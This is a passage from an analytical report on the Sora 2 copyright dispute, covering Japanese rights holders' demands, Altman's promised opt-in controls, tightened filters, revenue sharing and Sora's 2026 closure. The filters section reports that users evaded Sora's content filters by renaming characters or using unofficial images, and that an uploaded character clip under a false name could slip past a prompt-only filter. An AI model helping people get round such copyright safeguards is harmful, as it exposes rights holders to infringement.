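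Unlike CODA, the signatories explicitly demanded opt-in. Altman had already announced a move toward it, but they noted that he had done so personally on social media and that they could not confirm it was company policy. They did not ask for new laws, though Shueisha did in a separate statement the same day.

The signatories also said that the opt-out violated the principles of a World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) copyright treaty with 194 member countries. That figure fits the membership of WIPO, a United Nations agency, but fewer countries have joined the treaty. The treaty binds governments, so a copyright owner would still have to sue OpenAI under a country's national law.

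Copyright law does allow some opt-out systems. EU law lets commercial developers mine works unless the owner has reserved their rights, and Japan's own law gives owners even less control over training. The signatories' objection is much stronger against a service that generates and publishes recognisable characters, which was the target of their remark about the treaty.

Their demand for permission in training has the same weakness as CODA's, because Article 30-4 often makes permission unnecessary. The demand makes more sense as a negotiating position. Koji Okumura, a law professor at Keio University, had told the study group that developers may wonder why they should pay for something the law already allows, and that nobody knows what a training licence should cost. He suggested selling licences that cover both training and any recognisable output. Companies already have a rough idea of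 what it costs to license a character, and a developer that bought such a licence could let its users generate Pikachu without risking a lawsuit from the copyright owner.

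## What OpenAI changed, and the closure of Sora

OpenAI began to retreat from its opt-out rule before either Japanese body had contacted it. On 3 October 2025, three days after the launch, Sam Altman promised in a post on his personal blog to give character owners more control and a share of revenue. Within days, OpenAI made its filters much stricter. In March 2026, the company announced that it would close Sora, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with copyright.

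### Altman's post

In *Sora update #1*, Altman wrote that the owners of characters would soon get finer control over them, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness" but with additional settings. Under the likeness model, the cameo rule, Sora generated a real person only if that person had agreed. If OpenAI had applied the same rule to characters, Sora would have blocked Pikachu until the character's owner gave permission.

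The additional settings might have resembled those that OpenAI was introducing for cameos. That weekend Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, said people could now attach written instructions to their likeness, such as not to use it in videos with political commentary, according to Field (2025), in *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*, a report for The Verge. A similar tool could have let Pikachu's owner allow videos of the character dancing but block videos of him shoplifting.

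However, Altman did not say whether Sora could use a character if its owner stayed silent, which is what separates opt-in from opt-out. Journalists reached opposite conclusions. *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls* inferred that OpenAI would block characters until their owners gave permission. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces sweeping new copyright rule for Sora 2* reported that creators would be able to opt out, and eWeek's headline was similar. The opt-in reading better fits the comparison with likeness, but Altman's promise to "let rightsholders decide how to proceed" fits both.

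Altman gave no date beyond "soon" and did not mention training, so copyright owners could not tell from the post whether OpenAI had trained Sora 2 on their films or would stop using them. He also warned that some "edge cases" would get through the filters.

He also promised that OpenAI would apply the same standard to everyone, which would have ended the imbalance Shiozaki had noticed between Disney's characters and Japanese ones. He said OpenAI would try out its approach in Sora and then extend it to its other products, but according to Kensaku Fukui, ChatGPT was still drawing exact likenesses of Japanese characters three weeks later.

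Altman praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" and said he was struck by the connection between users and Japanese content. He mentioned no complaint from Japan, and he presented the flood of anime clips, which Shiozaki had called a legal problem the day before, as evidence of demand.

In their joint statement of 31 October, the publishers reasonably doubted that a personal post amounted to company policy. OpenAI does not appear to have published a formal rule for characters in the app, or a reply to the IP Secretariat or CODA. When Taira said that OpenAI had complied on deletion, he was giving a minister's account of the company's position.

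### The filters

OpenAI began restricting Sora before it had fully explained the rule. When Altman published his post, Sora was already blocking terms such as "South Park" for some users, The Decoder reported. By about 8 October, Sora was refusing a wide range of prompts, according to 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails*. When the site's reporter asked for Dracula in Paris, the app displayed a message that the content might violate its guardrails "concerning similarity to third-party content."

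Sora also refused to generate Winnie the Pooh and Steamboat Willie, the 1928 version of Mickey Mouse, although both are in the public domain. Perhaps the filter could not distinguish them from Disney's later, protected versions. It also refused Dracula, which is harder to explain as the result of an objection because no single company owns him. These refusals suggest that OpenAI had started to block familiar characters by default, without waiting for complaints.

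Users soon found ways around the filters. Creative Bloq's *Did OpenAI really not see the Sora 2 copyright controversy coming* described people changing characters' names or using unofficial images. TheWrap's reporter generated his video of a dancing Godzilla after the filters had tightened. These examples don't show how often the filters failed, and nobody appears to have published a systematic test of how Sora 2 handled Japanese characters before and after the change.

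OpenAI's clearest written rule applied to software developers. On 6 October OpenAI opened Sora 2 to them through an API, a connection that lets other companies build a model into their own products. Reporters asked Altman that day how OpenAI would implement safeguards in the API, and he did not specifically answer, according to Field. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Video generation with Sora*, eventually stated: "Copyrighted characters and copyrighted music will be rejected." As written, this rule was stricter than opt-in because it made no exception for owners who had agreed. The rule did not cover the app, and it is unclear when OpenAI adopted it because the guide is undated.

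The guide also describes features that made the rule hard to enforce. A developer could supply an image as the first frame of a video. Developers could also upload a clip of a few seconds showing a non-human character, name the character and reuse it. OpenAI's example was a moss-covered teapot called Mossy. A developer could have uploaded a clip of Pikachu and named it Mossy, and a filter that checked only the prompt would have missed it. OpenAI told developers that reference images also had to follow the rules, so it presumably checked them too.

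Kiyoshi Shin described the same weakness to the government's study group on 24 October. He said OpenAI had taken precautions and users could no longer easily generate protected material. But the model could still reproduce an anime character if a user gave it the right words or a picture, according to the meeting's minutes. Any lapse in the filters could therefore let users generate the characters again.

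### Revenue sharing

Altman's second promise was that OpenAI would try to share some of its revenue from video generation with rights holders who wanted their characters generated. Users were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and he said OpenAI would "somehow" have to make money from this. He hoped to start sharing revenue very soon and expected to find the right model by trial and error.

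He did not say how large the owners' share would be or what would trigger a payment. The trigger matters when most videos have few viewers. If OpenAI paid per view, a Goku clip made for one group chat would earn the character's owner almost nothing. If it paid per video, the same clip would earn as much as one that went viral, but OpenAI would have to pay for clips that brought in no advertising revenue.

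Three days after the post, Altman told reporters that turning a profit on Sora was "not in my top 10 concerns." OpenAI did sell some credits, and its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* says customers can still spend those bought for ChatGPT and Sora on Codex, the company's coding tool. But OpenAI does not appear to have announced a general scheme for paying character owners, and no Japanese owner appears to have said publicly that it has opted in or been paid. Private agreements are possible, and CODA would not necessarily disclose its members' contracts.

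### Why OpenAI changed course

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | OpenAI releases Sora 2 |
| 2 October | Shiozaki calls the anime clips a legal and political problem |
| 3 October | Altman promises owners more control |
| 6 October | The IP Secretariat makes its request, and Hollywood's studios criticise OpenAI |
| About 8 October | Users report refusals of all kinds |
| 27 October | CODA sends its letter |

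The Secretariat's request and CODA's letter came after Altman's post, so neither could have caused it. The request might have hastened the stricter filters, which arrived in the same week, but the refusals that 404 Media described involved American and European characters. Shin was already describing the precautions in the past tense when CODA sent its letter.

Shiozaki's complaint came first, by a day, and Altman may have seen it or others like it. The American pressure is better documented. Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and legal experts predicted lawsuits if the policy didn't change, according to Cartoon Brew. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) noted that studios had recently sued other makers of AI image and video generators. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said in CNBC's *Sam Altman and the Sora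 copyright gamble* (2025) that many of the cartoon clips would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits." OpenAI had more immediate reason to fear lawsuits in the US than in Japan, where it had not yet launched the app.

Altman's post did not satisfy the studios. Charles Rivkin, chairman of their trade body, the Motion Picture Association, said in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that OpenAI, not copyright owners, remained responsible for preventing infringement. His objection applies to an opt-out form, and also to fine-grained controls if owners have to operate them. CODA made much the same argument three weeks later.

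At OpenAI's developer day on 6 October, Altman said the change came from speaking with stakeholders, and that people had reacted differently to the actual videos than to the idea of them. According to Field, he told reporters that video "felt more different to images than people expected." He said many rights owners were excited but wanted far more control, and that Sora had become popular faster than OpenAI had planned.

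This may well be true of the scale of the reaction, but it explains less convincingly why OpenAI needed to hear the objection at all. The company had notified studios before the launch and, by Altman's account, had discussed the matter at length. Its general counsel, Che Chang, also told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI had consulted owners before and after the release.

Some observers thought OpenAI had planned the reversal. In *After successful Sora PR, Sam Altman switches from opt-out to opt-in* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, the law professor Ed Lee called the reversal predictable and accused OpenAI of orchestrating its launches for maximum coverage. Chang laughed this off and told Bloomberg Law that he would have handled a publicity stunt differently.

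The Decoder suggested a milder explanation, that OpenAI may have been testing how people would react if AI made copyright infringement normal. Altman's remarks at the developer day lend this some support. He said people paid attention to OpenAI's technology only once it was released, and that letting the world experience it was the only way he knew to prepare society. A company that believes this could start with a loose rule and tighten it after complaints, without having planned a scandal. The order of events fits that account, but it would also fit if OpenAI had misjudged how copyright owners would respond.

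### The closure

OpenAI was still improving Sora shortly before deciding to close it. On 12 March 2026 it gave developers longer videos and higher resolution, and on 19 March it added an editor to the app, according to TechInformed. It announced the closure on 24 March, then shut down the app and website on 26 April and the API on 24 September.

In Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), a company spokesperson said the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world to advance robotics. Axios also noted that Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* described a shift towards coding tools and business customers. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI wanted to move resources to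 more profitable work.

These explanations, none of which mentions copyright, are consistent with what OpenAI had said about Sora from the start. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at the October developer day that the need for more computing power was the "number-one lesson" of the launch. Stricter filters might have made the app less attractive, and the prospect of lawsuits might have given OpenAI less reason to keep it, but there is no public evidence that either affected the decision.

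OpenAI told CODA about the closure on 27 March, three days after the public announcement. CODA published the news on 1 April in *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service*. According to the Japanese version, CODA had kept sharing infringement reports and holding talks with OpenAI on protecting owners' rights after its October letter. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI engaged with the Japanese industry. CODA did not say what OpenAI had offered, or whether the two sides had made progress on training.

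CODA called the closure a *kugiri* in its efforts, a word closer in meaning to "the end of a stage" than to the English translation "milestone", which sounds like a claim of success. CODA did not say that its letter had caused the closure, and it warned that other companies were already offering similar services.

The closure also did not remove clips already posted on other networks. OpenAI said it would permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora, after a final export period if it offered one. If that data includes prompts, the deletion could make it harder for a copyright owner to prove that a user had asked for a character by name.

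The Sora model may return. In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was in talks with a startup that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders include Peebles, who had led Sora, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, according to Zhidongxi's *OpenAI's Discarded Piece Back in Play* (2026), a Chinese summary of the report. The startup would adapt Sora, sell software or services based on it, and give OpenAI shares in return. The parties had not settled whether the startup would get the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. If it did, the startup rather than OpenAI could decide how to filter the model, which can still draw Goku.

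### CODA's survey of other services

When CODA announced Sora's closure, it also said it would begin a full investigation of generative AI services in fiscal 2026, which started in April, as part of a project commissioned by the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. CODA does not appear to have published a full report of the results. Its *Statement on the Current State of Copyright Infringement by Generative AI Services*, dated 27 May, describes problems in current services, but it is unclear whether these findings came from the investigation.

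CODA said that services were producing famous Japanese works or close likenesses of them, sometimes from completely unrelated prompts. A user could take part in infringement without noticing. According to the Japanese text, CODA also found that when asked about an image or video they had just made, the services would name the work it resembled. CODA took this as confirmation of a link between the output and the work. This is weaker evidence about training than it may seem, because a service can recognise Pikachu without having learned to draw him from the official films.

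CODA had also changed its demands. Its October letter had asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission. CODA now asked AI companies to check continually for close likenesses of its members' works and prevent them, and to stop unlicensed training on those works if such likenesses were appearing. A company whose model produced no close likenesses could apparently continue training without a licence.

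The new condition brings CODA's position closer to Article 30-4. In May, CODA acknowledged that provision and argued that training which leads to close likenesses has an enjoyment purpose, at least alongside any other purpose. This answers a question its October letter left open. But the argument infers the developer's purpose from the model's output, and under the official guidance that inference depends partly on how often the likenesses appear. CODA's three findings are descriptions without rates, so a survey of how often each service produces such likenesses would help its case considerably more.
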